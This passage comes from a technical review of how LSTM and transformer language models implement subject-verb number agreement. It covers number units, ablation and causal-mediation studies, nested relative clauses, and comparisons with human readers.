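where $\sigma$ maps large negative sums to nearly 0 and large positive sums to nearly 1. If the other inputs cancel out and unit 1150 contributes −4, the gate is at 0.02. If it contributes +4, the gate is at 0.98. (These values are again invented.) In the real network, the weights from unit 1150 to the input gates of 776 and 988 lie 16.2 and 7.2 standard deviations below the average incoming weight. Those to the forget gates lie 8.1 and 11.2 above it. As long as unit 1150 is positive, then, it pushes both number units to keep what they have and ignore new nouns. When it turns negative after the main verb, it pushes them to clear their content and accept a new subject.

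All of this is inferred from weights and recorded activity. The ablations provide much weaker evidence about unit 1150. When Lakretz and colleagues switched off the syntax units as a group, accuracy fell more than after random ablations of the same size. The drop was clear for singular subjects with plural attractors (p < 0.001) and marginal for plural subjects with singular attractors (p = 0.052). But the group contains other units, most of them with no recognisable pattern, and any of them could have caused the drop. When the researchers removed each of the 1,300 units individually, unit 1150 was not one of the two that stood out. Perhaps other units can control the gates when it is missing. A more direct test, which they did not run, would force unit 1150 to a negative value in the middle of "The boy near the cars" and check whether unit 988 then stores the number of *cars*.

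Later accounts make stronger claims. Lakretz, Dehaene and King (2020), in *What Limits Our Capacity to Process Nested Long-Range Dependencies in Sentence Comprehension?*, say that the connections from the syntax unit were "shown to be crucial" for writing and erasing number. The weights make that likely, but nobody had tested this by cutting those connections.

Some support comes from a study that was not about agreement. In *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models*, Chien, Zhang and Honey (2020) gave the same network the second half of long sentences from *Anna Karenina*, either after the real first half or after unrelated text. They measured how many words it took for the difference in each unit's activity between the two conditions to halve. This took fewer than three words for about 70% of the units, but about seven for unit 1150, the 64th longest time among the 635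 units they could measure.

Units 776 and 988 needed only about three words. They can still be long-range units, because the two halves of each sentence met at a comma and *and*, where a new clause with its own subject often begins, and a unit that stores the subject's number should drop its old content there. Dozens of other units in the ranking hold information for as long as unit 1150 does, and nobody knew what most of them stored.

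### Searching for units that work together

Removing units one at a time can miss those that matter only in combination. Trying all combinations is impractical, since 1,300 units already form 844,350 pairs. De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, turned the search into a training problem. Their method learns which units to overwrite and what to write into them:

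$$\hat{h} = (1 - m)\odot h + m \odot b$$

The mask $m$ is 1 for the chosen units and 0 for all others, $b$ holds the new values, and $\odot$ denotes unit-by-unit multiplication. Training adjusts $m$ and $b$ until the network gives the other verb form the higher probability. A constraint limits the number of chosen units, and a penalty discourages changes to the network's other predictions.

Overwriting an average of 3.3 units at every word flipped the verb in 99.3% of sentences. The search picked unit 776 in all 25 runs and unit 988 in 44% of them. It also found four units that the single-unit ablations had missed, two of which, 79 and 498, it picked in every run. If the numbering is the same as in the 2019 study, all four are in the first layer.

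De Cao and colleagues could still flip 88.8% of the verbs by overwriting five units at the subject alone. Those five did not include 776 or 988. The researchers suggest that the chosen units set up a memory that other units then hold. If so, the first layer registers the subject's number and the second keeps it until the verb. The results were almost the same in five more networks trained from different random starting weights, where overwriting an average of 4.7 units flipped 88.7% of the verbs.

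These results show that a few units can control the verb's number. They don't show what normally sets those units, because the experimenters supplied the number themselves, as Giulianelli and colleagues had done with their nudge.

### Tracing the subject's influence

In *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*, Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020) studied how a small change in the subject's number spreads through the intact network. This avoided ablation's arbitrary choice of setting units to zero. They used the same English network and three of the 2019 templates.

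For a neutral starting point they took the midpoint between the vectors for *boy* and *boys*. As the input moves from this midpoint to the actual noun, the gap $q$ between the scores of the correct and the wrong verb changes. By the chain rule of calculus, the influence of the input $x$ on $q$ is a sum over all the paths through the network:

$$\frac{\partial q}{\partial x} = \sum_{\text{paths}}\;\prod_{(a \to b)\,\in\,\text{path}} \frac{\partial b}{\partial a}$$

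Each path is a chain of gates and cells, and its influence is the product of each link's effect on the next. "The boy greets" has 16 paths, and "The boy near the cars greets" has 6,946.

The storage route from the walk-through had the largest positive influence in every type of sentence. It enters the first layer's memory through the candidate value, moves up to the second layer in the same way, stays in the second layer's cells until the verb, and then leads to the output. Lu and colleagues next split the second-layer part of this route into 650 routes, one for each cell, and cells 776 and 988 stood out again.

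For singular subjects, the main path carries 47% of the total positive influence when the verb directly follows the subject, 10% when a phrase with another noun comes between them, and 7% when an adverb comes between them as well. For plural subjects, the shares are 33%, 5% and 3%. Lu and colleagues argue that even 3% is a lot for one path out of more than 40,000. That is fair, but most of the influence still travels by other paths, so they also tested the main path with an intervention.

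In this test, the researchers kept the activity on some paths and replaced all other activity with its average over many sentences. The figures are averages over the four singular and plural combinations of the two nouns in sentences like "The boy near the cars greets".

| What the network keeps | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything | 87% |
| Everything except the subject's main path | 51% |
| Only the subject's main path | 70% |
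| Everything except the second noun's main path | 93% |

The full network did better on these sentences in the 2019 study, so these figures are best compared with one another. The network depends on the subject's path, and that path alone preserves much of its behaviour. With only this path left, accuracy was about the same for congruent and incongruent sentences, so the attractor no longer reduced accuracy.

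Unlike Lakretz and colleagues, Lu and colleagues find that units 776 and 988 both matter for singular and plural subjects, and that both matter even when the verb directly follows the subject. The results may be less contradictory than they look. Unit 988 is active for *boy* and inactive for *boys*, so its inactivity also distinguishes plural subjects, but setting an inactive unit to zero changes nothing. The values that De Cao and colleagues learned are consistent with this explanation. The best value for each unit was −1.00 for flipping the verb in one direction and positive for flipping it in the other (0.52 for 776 and 0.19 for 988). Both units may well contribute when the verb directly follows the subject too, but the short-range units can produce agreement without them, so an ablation would not reveal their contribution.

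The attractor's influence is a more serious complication. Lu and colleagues found that it follows the same kind of path as the subject's, but is weaker and pushes in the wrong direction. This resembles the blurred rule from the toy example, in which one mechanism mostly picks the subject and partly picks the attractor. But each path in this analysis runs through a whole layer, and the second layer contains the short-range units as well as 776 and 988. They also looked at single cells and found that some of the attractor's harmful influence passes through 776 and 988. The gates of these long-range units therefore probably let in a little of the attractor's influence, but nobody had measured how much of the harm came through them and how much through the short-range units.

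### Twenty Italian networks

A single network could have developed two such units by chance. In their later comparison of networks with people, Lakretz and colleagues repeated the ablations on the Italian network that Gulordava and colleagues had trained, and on 19 more that differed only in their random starting weights. They used test sentences such as "Il ragazzo accanto alla donna conosce" (the boy next to the woman knows).

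Number information was less concentrated in the Italian networks. Removing a single unit did not bring any of the 20 networks to chance accuracy. In the original network, removing the most important unit, 815, lowered accuracy from 94% to 75% for plural subjects with a singular attractor, and from 98% to 95% for singular subjects with a plural attractor. The researchers therefore ranked the units by their individual effects and removed the top two together, then the top three, and so on. For plural subjects, removing two units brought average accuracy to chance, and every network reached chance with fewer than four removed. Removing more lowered the average to about 10%, so the networks produced the singular verb nearly every time.

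Either a singular default or the singular attractor could explain that result. If the attractor were responsible, a plural attractor should similarly lower accuracy on sentences with singular subjects. Accuracy on those sentences stayed higher throughout, which favours the default.

In 19 of the 20 networks, the most important unit had the same gate pattern as the English number units. The input gate opened at the subject and then shut, and the forget gate kept the content until the verb. Seven of these units stored both singular and plural, one as a positive value and the other as a negative one, so a network does not need separate units for them.

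Italian adjectives also agree in gender, as in "Il bambino accanto alla madre è bello" (the boy near the mother is pretty), where *bello* is masculine like *bambino*. The same procedure found a few units that carry gender information past an attractor. Removing the top three reduced accuracy to 56% for masculine subjects and 52% for feminine ones. The results showed no sign of a default gender.

Lakretz and colleagues also found ten short-range number units in the original Italian network. They did not look for syntax units because they lacked the language resources, but they argued that similar units must exist, since the networks handle long-distance agreement. The Italian work therefore confirms that LSTMs store number and gender in a few cells with well-timed gates. The evidence that a syntax unit controls this timing still comes only from the English network.

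### A structure-guided route beside a cue

Linzen and Baroni (2020), in *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning*, a review for linguists, describe the English network as having a "genuine syntax-based rule" for agreement, plus a set of cells that rely on linear distance. The distance-based cells are well established, since the ten short-range units encode the number of the most recent noun and removing them makes the network less accurate on easy sentences.

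The word "rule" needs more caution. The subject is the first noun in every template that the English ablations used, as in the sentences of Jumelet and colleagues, so a unit that simply stored the first noun's number could have produced the same results. The evidence against this simpler reading comes mostly from recorded activity. Unit 1150 stays active past the verb of a relative clause, which is hard to explain with a mechanism based on word order. And in Italian sentences like "The son says that the friend next to the boy knows", the main number unit stops storing the number of *son* after *says* and then stores the number of *friend*. The stored number therefore does seem to be the subject's, although the ablations could not have shown this.

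Even if Linzen and Baroni are right about the stored number, the network as a whole does not fit the rule hypothesis, which requires a single mechanism for every construction. The short-range units can handle "The boy greets" without the long-range ones, and they favour the wrong verb after "The boy near the cars". They are a separate route that follows a different noun, as the cue hypothesis predicts. But a mere collection of cues would not need a cell that ignores every noun between the subject and its verb, so a mixture of the two hypotheses describes this network best. The structure-guided part is also very small. It can protect the number of only one subject at a time, and a relative clause can introduce a second subject before the first subject's verb appears.

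## Agreement inside and across nested relative clauses

If a network can carry only one subject's number past other nouns, it cannot also track a second long dependency between a subject and its verb nested inside the first. Lakretz and colleagues drew this conclusion from the number units they had found, then tested it as a prediction about both the network and people.

### One store for two subjects

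Their example is "The boy that the farmer near the fathers watches knows the daughters". *Boy* is the subject of *knows*. The relative clause between them has its own subject, *farmer*, and verb, *watches*. The link from *farmer* to *watches* is the inner dependency, and the link from *boy* to *knows* is the outer one.

The long-range unit stores a singular at *boy*, and its input gate then stays shut until *knows*. Only the short-range units can therefore store the number of *farmer*, and they switch to plural at *fathers*. As a result, no unit reliably holds the number of *farmer* when the network has to predict *watches*. The outer verb, *knows*, should be easier to predict, although it is farther from its subject, because the long-range unit still holds the number of *boy*.

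In this sentence, the network may get *watches* right by luck, since *boy* is also singular. Varying the number of the other two nouns shows where we should expect errors.

| Beginning (the inner verb should be *watches*) | Long-range units hold | Short-range units hold |
|---|---|---|
| The boy that the farmer near the father … | singular | singular |
| The boy that the farmer near the fathers … | singular | plural |
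| The boys that the farmer near the father … | plural | singular |
| The boys that the farmer near the fathers … | plural | plural |

In the last row both routes favour *watch*, which is wrong. In the two middle rows, the outcome depends on which route is stronger.

The network should fail only if both dependencies are long and both are open at the same time. In "The boy near the cars says that the farmer near the fathers watches the daughters", the long-range unit no longer needs to store the number of *boy* after *says*, so it can store the number of *farmer*. In "The boy that the farmer watches knows the daughters", the inner verb comes right after its subject, so the short-range units may be enough.

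### The network fails where it should

Lakretz and colleagues varied these two conditions separately, which gave them four types of sentence. They used the Italian network because it handled nested sentences better than the English one, and they generated 4,096 sentences of each type. The results in the table are for sentences whose two subjects differ in number.

| Type | Example in translation | Prediction for the second subject's verb | Result |
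|---|---|---|---|
| Successive, short | The son says that the boy loves | good | almost no errors |
| Successive, long | The son says that the friend next to the boy knows | good | almost no errors |
| Nested, short | The son that the boy observes avoids | none | many errors, but better than chance |
| Nested, long | The son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids | poor | worse than chance |

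Up to the inner verb, a nested sentence is the same as its successive counterpart except that it lacks the word *says*, so the number of nouns and the distance between them can't explain the failure. The network also did better than chance on the outer verb in both types of nested sentence.

The recorded activity fits this account. The most important number unit kept the outer subject's number until the outer verb, even when the inner subject and verb had the opposite number. The second most important unit did so less reliably and the third did not, so there was no spare unit to store the inner subject's number.

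These results come from recordings, and the ablations covered only sentences with a single long dependency. A more direct test would be to switch off the top unit in the nested sentences. Accuracy on the outer verb should then fall. Accuracy on the inner verb should rise when the two subjects differ in number, because the unit would no longer push the model toward the outer subject's number.

A reviewer suggested that the network had trained on too little text. Lakretz and colleagues reply that it trained on about 80 million words, while children hear fewer than 30 million in their first three years, and that long nested sentences are rare for both. They also cite an experiment with artificial sentences, where networks trained on up to five levels of nesting still failed at greater depths. Training on more deeply nested sentences may therefore raise the depth a network can handle without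 removing the limit.

### Sixty-one Italian speakers

To find out whether people have the same weakness, Lakretz and colleagues recruited 61 native Italian speakers who were studying psychology in Milan. Each student read 540 sentences, one word every half second. A third of the sentences had a verb with the wrong number, as in "the brother that the student welcome loves the farmers". Students pressed a key when they noticed a violation, and the researchers counted each missed violation as an error.

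If people also rely on a very small store, they should make more errors on the inner verb than on the outer one when the subjects differ in number. As predicted, a mismatch between the subjects raised the error rate more on the inner verb than on the outer one, whether the inner dependency was short (p = 0.02) or long (p = 0.008). Distance can't explain this, because the outer verb is always farther from its subject.

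A mismatch was also expected to do more harm when the inner dependency was longer, as it had in the network, but this prediction failed. The students missed somewhat more wrong verbs in the long version, but the effect of a mismatch was not significantly larger there. They also stayed above chance on the inner verb of the long nested sentences, where the network had fallen below chance.

The margin was narrow (p = 0.028), and chance performance means something slightly different for the network and the students. The network predicts one of two verb forms before the verb appears, while a student has to notice a wrong form afterwards. A student who is reluctant to press the key will miss many wrong verbs even without confusing any nouns.

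Lakretz and colleagues suggest that the difference may be one of degree, with the network able to track one long dependency and people able to track two but not three. They point out that a different theory, in which readers search their memory for a matching subject and sometimes retrieve the wrong noun, also predicts more errors on the inner verb. The shared error pattern is therefore weak evidence that people have anything like number units.

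### Transformers stumble over three words

In a transformer, the number of *farmer* remains available at that word's position, and an attention head can retrieve it when the model predicts the verb. The argument about a single store therefore doesn't apply, and nested clauses should be much less of a problem.

In *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2022) tested agreement inside and across nested relative clauses. They used four sizes of GPT-2, which reads from left to right, and two of RoBERTa, which predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides. On sentences like "The keys that the man holds are", the GPT-2 models made almost no errors on the inner verb, "holds". The largest was also nearly perfect on the outer verb, "are".

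Then the researchers added a three-word phrase, such as "near the cabinet", after the inner subject. When that subject was singular and stood between two plural nouns ("The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are"), every GPT-2 model did worse than chance on the inner verb, "holds". The RoBERTa models did too, and they also fell below chance when all three nouns switched number ("The key that the men near the cabinet hold is"). So did the English LSTM used as a baseline. On the outer verb, the GPT-2 models and the LSTM stayed above chance.

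Lakretz and colleagues report below-chance accuracy only when both other nouns differ in number from the inner subject. A rule that stores the number of only one noun, here *keys*, should already fail when *keys* alone differs from *man*. The pattern looks more like a vote in which two wrong nouns outweigh the right one, but an imprecise rule that spreads its weight over the three nouns would give the same result.

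The GPT-2 models and the LSTM also made more errors when the verb had to be singular. This is compatible with the singular default that Jumelet and colleagues found in the same LSTM. If plural nouns provide a strong signal and singular nouns a weak one, a singular *man* does little to offset the plural *keys* and *cabinets*. Lakretz and colleagues instead suggest that the bias depends on which verb form is marked. In English the singular verb carries the extra ending, while in Italian the plural form is marked, and the Italian LSTMs had the opposite bias.

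On the short nested sentences, the English LSTM made more errors on the outer verb than on the inner one, while the Italian network made more on the inner verb. Long-range units evidently don't preserve the outer subject's number equally well in every network. The researchers also tested two Italian transformers, but these failed on the outer verb even in the short sentences, probably because they were undertrained.

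The other subject can also influence a model's prediction even when the model gets the verb right. *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (2026) measured the probability models assigned to the verb of an inner subject, *officer* or *officers*, when the outer subject was *marine* or *marines*. Most models showed some attraction to the outer subject. Neither the individual models nor the group as a whole predicted how long people take to read such sentences.

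### Was the comparison fair?

Andrew Lampinen, an AI researcher, objected to the comparison because the students in Milan had received instructions, practice sentences and feedback after every answer, whereas the models had to continue a sentence without any context. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024), a survey for philosophers and linguists, and *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) both describe what happened when Lampinen gave models some help too.

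The tests used two versions of the language model Chinchilla, with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, and each test sentence came after a few example sentences. Lappin reports that with two examples, the smaller model did at least as well as people and surpassed them on the more complex sentences. The larger model surpassed people on almost every nested structure. Both models did considerably better with eight examples.

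Lampinen also reanalysed the human data. Even after training, people seemed to perform near chance the first few times they saw the hardest structures. Practice during the experiment apparently contributed to the human advantage.

Size alone does not seem to explain the models' success. Millière notes that GPT-3, though much larger than GPT-2, also failed to get above chance on the hardest condition in a public benchmark. The models succeeded because they were given examples in the prompt. Examples don't change a model's weights, so a model that succeeds after being given two must already have had some means of connecting the inner verb to the right noun, but other signals had more influence on its answers when there were no examples.

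It is less clear how the model does this. In both the short and the long nested sentences, the inner verb agrees with the second noun. If the examples have the same structure, high accuracy can't rule out that the model has only learned to match the first verb with the second noun, without using the clause at all.

### Deeper nesting in newer models

Several recent tests of nesting use comprehension questions instead of comparing verb forms. They are relevant because answering "What did the dog do?" also requires matching a noun to its verb. Hardt (2025) tested four models in *Sparks of Pure Competence in LLMs* and found that GPT-4 remained highly accurate with three or four levels of embedding, while people and the other models did not.

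Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, used sentences like "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat" and asked, for instance, who the student liked. People answered 32.3% of such questions correctly. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 answered 98% correctly, while a small Gemma model with 4 billion parameters answered 35% correctly.

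Part of this large gap comes from the task. People saw each word for 400 milliseconds and couldn't go back, while a model can attend to every word when it answers. The questions also always concerned the innermost clause. In the example, that clause's subject and verb (*student liked*) are adjacent, as in the short nested sentences that GPT-2 had already mastered. The 98% is therefore weak evidence about long dependencies nested inside other dependencies.

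Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, asked about every noun in sentences with up to six levels of nesting. They also compared plausible sentences with implausible ones of the same structure, such as "The bicycle that the airplane that the train pedaled past whistled at taxied". A model that follows the structure should do about equally well on both. The table gives accuracy for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, on the easiest questions, which were about who did what.

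| Levels of embedding | Plausible | Implausible | Plausible, with reasoning | Implausible, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2% | 95.4% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| 3 | 84.1% | 66.9% | 97.9% | 93.4% |
| 6 | 80.9% | 43.0% | 94.6% | 91.9% |

"With reasoning" means that the model wrote out intermediate steps before it answered. Plausibility hardly matters with one level of nesting, but with six it makes a difference of 38 points when the model answers at once. Reasoning nearly eliminates this difference. Without reasoning, the model seems to rely more on what usually happens in the world as the structure gets harder to follow, although some of the difference may arise because the two sets of sentences use different verbs.

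Madhusudan and colleagues also put the questions to 24 people, using one plausible and one implausible sentence at each of four levels. Accuracy on the plausible sentences fell from 83% to 67% and then 39%, before rising to 72%. With so few sentences, these changes may just reflect the choice of sentences.

### Depth and the rule hypothesis

A speaker can know a rule and still fail to apply it in deeply nested sentences. People struggle with "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died", but linguists usually say that their grammar allows the sentence and their memory is too limited to process it. Linguists call the grammar "competence" and what people manage in practice "performance". Someone who fails at first may succeed with more time, or with pencil and paper.

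*Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) argues that this defence cannot be used for language models, because there is no reason to think that more time or working memory would change their behaviour on nested sentences or agreement. Claude's results count against this, since time to reason raised its accuracy on the implausible sentences with six levels from 43.0% to 91.9%. Lampinen's examples had a similar effect on agreement itself. Still, a model that writes out who did what, clause by clause, may be using a different process from the one that picks a verb form in running text, and the rule hypothesis is about the second process.

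The LSTM appears to use its long-range units for the outer verb and its short-range units for an adjacent inner verb, even when it gets both right. This is evidence against a single rule for both verbs because, as Lakretz and colleagues point out, a fully recursive mechanism would presumably do the same thing at each level of the sentence.

This is a sensible solution for ordinary text, where long nested dependencies are rare. Sentences with nested clauses may push a network towards a more general solution. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) found that such sentences in the training data lead a language model to prefer rules based on hierarchical structure.

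A model's success on deeply nested clauses calls for the same caution. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) examined small transformers trained on nested brackets, where each closing bracket must match the right opening one. Probes could read properties of the nesting from the models' activations, but the models did not need that information to do the task. In a pilot experiment on agreement with a similar result, blocking a single attention link from the verb position to the subject reduced accuracy to about 50% in three of four training runs. The pilot's sentences contained only prepositional phrases, so it is unknown whether such a link would also connect a verb to its subject in a nested clause.

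## Causal mediation in transformers: adjacent and separated subjects

Attention can carry the subject's number over any distance, so a transformer could use the same components for "The athlete confuses" and "The mother behind the cars approves". In 2021 Finlayson and colleagues tested this by patching individual neurons in GPT-2 and two other transformers. They concluded that GPT-2 has two agreement mechanisms, one for subjects directly before the verb and one for subjects separated from it by any other word. The neurons behave differently in the two cases, but much of the difference may come from where in the sentence they applied the patch.

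### Total and indirect effects

Their method, causal mediation analysis, comes from research on questions like the side effects of drugs. A drug may give patients headaches, for which they take aspirin, and the aspirin may also affect the disease. The analysis separates the drug's effect through the aspirin from the rest of its effect. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied the method to gender bias in language models. They changed a word in the input and treated each neuron, like the aspirin, as a possible route from that word to the output.

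For agreement, the changed word is the subject. Finlayson and colleagues start from the ratio of the two verb forms after a prompt $u$:

$$y(u) = \frac{P(\text{wrong form} \mid u)}{P(\text{right form} \mid u)}$$

They then swap the subject's number but keep the same verb form on top of the fraction. The total effect is the relative change in the ratio:

$$\text{TE} = \frac{y_{\text{swap}}}{y} - 1 = \frac{1}{y_{\text{sg}}\; y_{\text{pl}}} - 1$$

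Here $y_{\text{sg}}$ and $y_{\text{pl}}$ are the probability of the wrong verb form divided by that of the right one, for the singular and the plural subject. Suppose that after "The athlete" the wrong form, *confuse*, is 0.02 times as probable as *confuses*, and that after "The athletes" the wrong form, *confuses*, is 0.05 times as probable as *confuse*. Changing *athlete* to *athletes* then raises the ratio of *confuse* to *confuses* from 0.02 to 1/0.05 = 20, a thousandfold increase, so the total effect is 1/(0.02 × 0.05) − 1 = 999.

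The natural indirect effect measures how much of this change one neuron can produce. To calculate it, the researchers patch neuron $z$ with its value from the swapped prompt:

$$\text{NIE}(z) = \frac{y_{z \leftarrow \text{swap}}}{y} - 1$$

If this patch raises the ratio from 0.02 to 0.03, the indirect effect is 0.5. A negative value means the patch made the originally correct verb more probable. A "neuron" here is one entry in the vector the model keeps for a word position, and layer 0 is the word's initial vector, before any attention. Patching every neuron at once would give the total effect.

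### Six constructions and what separates the verb from its subject

Finlayson and colleagues extended the templates that Lakretz and colleagues had used for LSTMs, and sampled 300 prompts for each structure.

| Construction | Example | Between subject and verb |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The athlete confuses | nothing |
| Within an object relative | The friend that the lawyers like | nothing |
| Across one adverb | The kids gently admire | 1 word |
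| Across two adverbs | The father openly and deliberately avoids | 3 words |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The mother behind the cars approves | 3 words |
| Across an object relative | The farmer that the parents love confuses | 4 words |

In the second construction, the verb is *like*, its subject is *lawyers*, and *friend* is an attractor that comes before the subject. Omitting *that* from the relative clauses made little difference to where in the network the effects occurred.

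The experiments used GPT-2 in five sizes, from a compressed 6-layer version to a 48-layer one. They also used Transformer-XL, which reads left to right like GPT-2 but can use more of the preceding text, and XLNet, which learns to predict the words of a sentence in many different orders.

When subject and verb are adjacent, GPT-2's total effects range from about 1,000 to 5,000 across model sizes. If singular and plural subjects contributed equally, an effect of 1,000 would mean that the right form is about 32 times as probable as the wrong one, and 5,000 would mean about 71 times. Models with random weights have total effects near zero. Larger models usually get more verbs right, but they do not consistently have larger effects.

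Adverbs between the subject and the verb raise the total effect. Finlayson and colleagues suspect that an adverb signals that a verb is coming, which makes both verb forms more probable, especially the correct one. The verb probabilities they plot support this. Intervening nouns lower the total effect. The total effects are averages of ratios, so a few sentences can dominate them. For example, if nine sentences have an effect of 100 and one has an effect of 10,000, the average is 1,090.

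When a prepositional phrase separates the subject from the verb, the number of the attractor hardly changes the total effect. The attractor may still influence GPT-2, because the total effect stays the same if the attractor multiplies the odds of the plural verb by the same factor for singular and plural subjects. Suppose a plural attractor quadruples those odds. In the example above, the ratio for the singular subject rises from 0.02 to 0.08, and the ratio for the plural subject falls from 0.05 to 0.0125. Their product is still 0.001, so the total effect is still 999.

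A second measure in the paper, the grammaticality margin, avoids this problem. It is 1/*y*, calculated separately for singular and plural subjects, so it would be 50 and 20 in the first example. In GPT-2 Medium, the margin is higher when the attractor has the same number as the subject, so the attractor does affect the choice of verb. The effect is especially large in clauses like "The friends that the lawyer likes", even though the subject is right next to the verb. Compared with a simple sentence, the plural *friends* greatly lowers the margin for *lawyer* and greatly raises it for *lawyers*.

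Competition between the nouns doesn't fully explain the margins. "Behind the cars" lowers the margin even when both nouns are plural, while "openly and deliberately", which is just as long, has little effect. Plural subjects also have higher margins than singular ones in every construction. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that the plural may be GPT-2's default and compare this with the default that Jumelet and colleagues found in an LSTM, although the LSTM's default was the singular.

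### Two profiles across the layers

To find where number matters in the network, Finlayson and colleagues patched each neuron separately and plotted the indirect effects of the top 5% in each layer. When the subject and verb are adjacent, these effects keep growing towards the top of GPT-2. When anything separates them, even a single adverb, the effects peak at layer 0 and again, more noticeably, in the upper-middle layers, then fall to zero in the uppermost layers.

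All five sizes of GPT-2 show both profiles, as does Transformer-XL. In the larger GPT-2 models, the effects are smaller and spread over more layers. In XLNet, every construction has a profile like GPT-2's for sentences with separated subjects, with effects near zero in the last layer.

Finlayson and colleagues think the two profiles reflect two mechanisms, which they compare to the short- and long-range units in LSTMs. They conjecture that XLNet has only one because its training on many word orders discourages a special solution for adjacent words.

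When the researchers plotted all neurons instead of only the top 5%, the effects were smaller but the curves had the same shape, so the selection did not create the contrast.

### One mechanism could produce both profiles

The position of the patch is a more serious problem for Finlayson and colleagues' interpretation. They followed the method of Vig and colleagues, who always patched neurons at the position of the word they had swapped. If Finlayson and colleagues did the same, they patched only at the subject.

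GPT-2 predicts each word from the vector at the preceding word. After "The athlete", it therefore predicts the verb from the subject's vector, and top-layer neurons at *athlete* affect the output directly. After "The kids gently", it predicts the verb from the vector at *gently*, so the information that *kids* is plural can affect the prediction only if an attention head copies it there. After the last layer's attention heads have run, changing the vector at *kids* can no longer affect the predicted verb.

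A single mechanism would then produce different profiles in the two cases by storing number at the subject and, where necessary, copying it to the position before the verb. For separated subjects, a patch at the subject should have an effect until the copying takes place and none in the top layers, which is what the researchers found. This also explains why adding one adverb changes the profile. It doesn't explain why the effects dip between layer 0 and the upper-middle layers, but perhaps the information is spread over more neurons there.

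The same account would explain XLNet's single profile. *XLNet* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2019) describes a model that predicts each word from a separate set of vectors, at the word's own position. The subject's vector never produces the verb directly, even in "The athlete confuses", so the information always has to move to the verb's position. Information moves in a similar way in Gemma 2B, a later model that predicts each word at the position of the preceding one. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024) reports that patches at the subject strongly affect the verb in early layers, and that attention in layer 13 moves the number to the last position.

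But position can't be the whole explanation. Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, repeated the experiment in several languages and again found two profiles, including in BERT. BERT, like RoBERTa, predicts a hidden word at that word's own position. If only the position of the patch mattered, BERT should show only one profile, as XLNet does.

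Mueller, Xia and Linzen say their results don't settle whether the model has two mechanisms or one whose output it uses differently in different sentences. They also tested whether the neurons behind agreement simply track common word pairs. In multilingual BERT and in XGLM, a multilingual model that reads from left to right, they found almost no overlap between the 30 most influential neurons for agreement and those for pairs like "coaxial cable".

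### What patching one neuron at a time can miss

The effects of single neurons add up to only a small part of the effect of patching them all together. In gender-bias experiments on GPT-2 Small, Vig and colleagues found that the single-neuron effects summed to 4.0, while patching all the neurons together had an effect of 112.3. They conclude that neurons reinforce one another.

Part of this gap may come from using ratios. Suppose each of ten neurons multiplies the ratio by 1.5 regardless of the others. Each has an indirect effect of 0.5, so the sum is 5. Patched together, they multiply the ratio by 1.5¹⁰, or about 57.7, for an effect of 56.7. A large gap between the sum and the joint effect can therefore arise without any special interaction between neurons. Because of such gaps, the height of a single-neuron profile is a poor guide to how much a whole layer contributes.

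Patching one neuron at a time can also miss duplicates, because of the OR-gate problem described in the first section. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) warns that this leads researchers to overlook some causes entirely. Mueller, who co-led the 2021 study, also says that effects in neural networks usually add up, so each neuron's share is still measurable. At the time, nobody had demonstrated exact duplicates of this kind in a large language model.

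Redundancy may still matter for agreement. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, a 2023 paper that searched for circuits by training masks over a model's weights, is one place to look for evidence of it.

 That paper reports no circuit whose removal lowered agreement substantially, possibly because several parts of the network compute the subject's number independently.

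Patching neurons in groups gives a better idea of how many contribute. Mueller and colleagues did this in GPT-2 Medium, starting with the neurons that had the largest individual effects. On simple sentences, patching 17.5% of the neurons reproduced the total effect. The effect peaked at 25% and then declined, so the remaining neurons must include many that push the model towards the wrong verb form.

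In XGLM, the effect on simple sentences also peaked early, but across a singular relative clause, almost every additional group of neurons increased it. This suggests that agreement across a clause involves more neurons. Finlayson and colleagues had guessed the opposite because the effects of single neurons peaked lower when the subject and verb were separated.

### Do the constructions share neurons?

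Comparing the profiles of two constructions does not show whether the same neurons produce them, so Finlayson and colleagues took the top 5% of neurons in each layer for each construction and counted how many the constructions had in common. Two random selections of this size would share about 5% of their neurons.

They compared the overlaps with a table of how similar the constructions should be, based on features such as the distance between subject and verb, the presence of a relative clause, and whether the attractor is singular or plural. For each model, they reported the layer that best matched this table. In GPT-2 Medium, this was layer 21 of 24, where similar constructions tended to share more neurons. Choosing the best layer makes the match look closer than it is in most of the network, but the match did arise without explicit training on syntax.

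This graded sharing fits neither two cleanly separate mechanisms nor a single mechanism that uses the same neurons everywhere. In Transformer-XL, the overlap was higher overall, and simple sentences shared more neurons with the attractor sentences than the researchers had expected. The attractor's number also mattered more in this model than the type of phrase. Sentences with a singular noun in a relative clause shared more neurons with prepositional-phrase sentences than with those that had a plural noun in the same kind of clause. A rule that ignored attractors would not need different neurons for singular and plural ones.

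The original interpretation is hardest to defend for XLNet. XLNet's constructions shared fewer neurons than those in the other two models, as Finlayson and colleagues acknowledge, and similar constructions still shared more than dissimilar ones. If XLNet's single profile came from a unified mechanism, its constructions should share many neurons, and to a similar extent. The shape of a profile is therefore poor evidence for how many mechanisms a model has.

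In the top layer of GPT-2 and Transformer-XL, the overlap dropped to almost nothing. The position of the patch may explain this too. If no top-layer neuron at the subject can affect a separated verb, the top 5% of neurons in that layer are an arbitrary selection.

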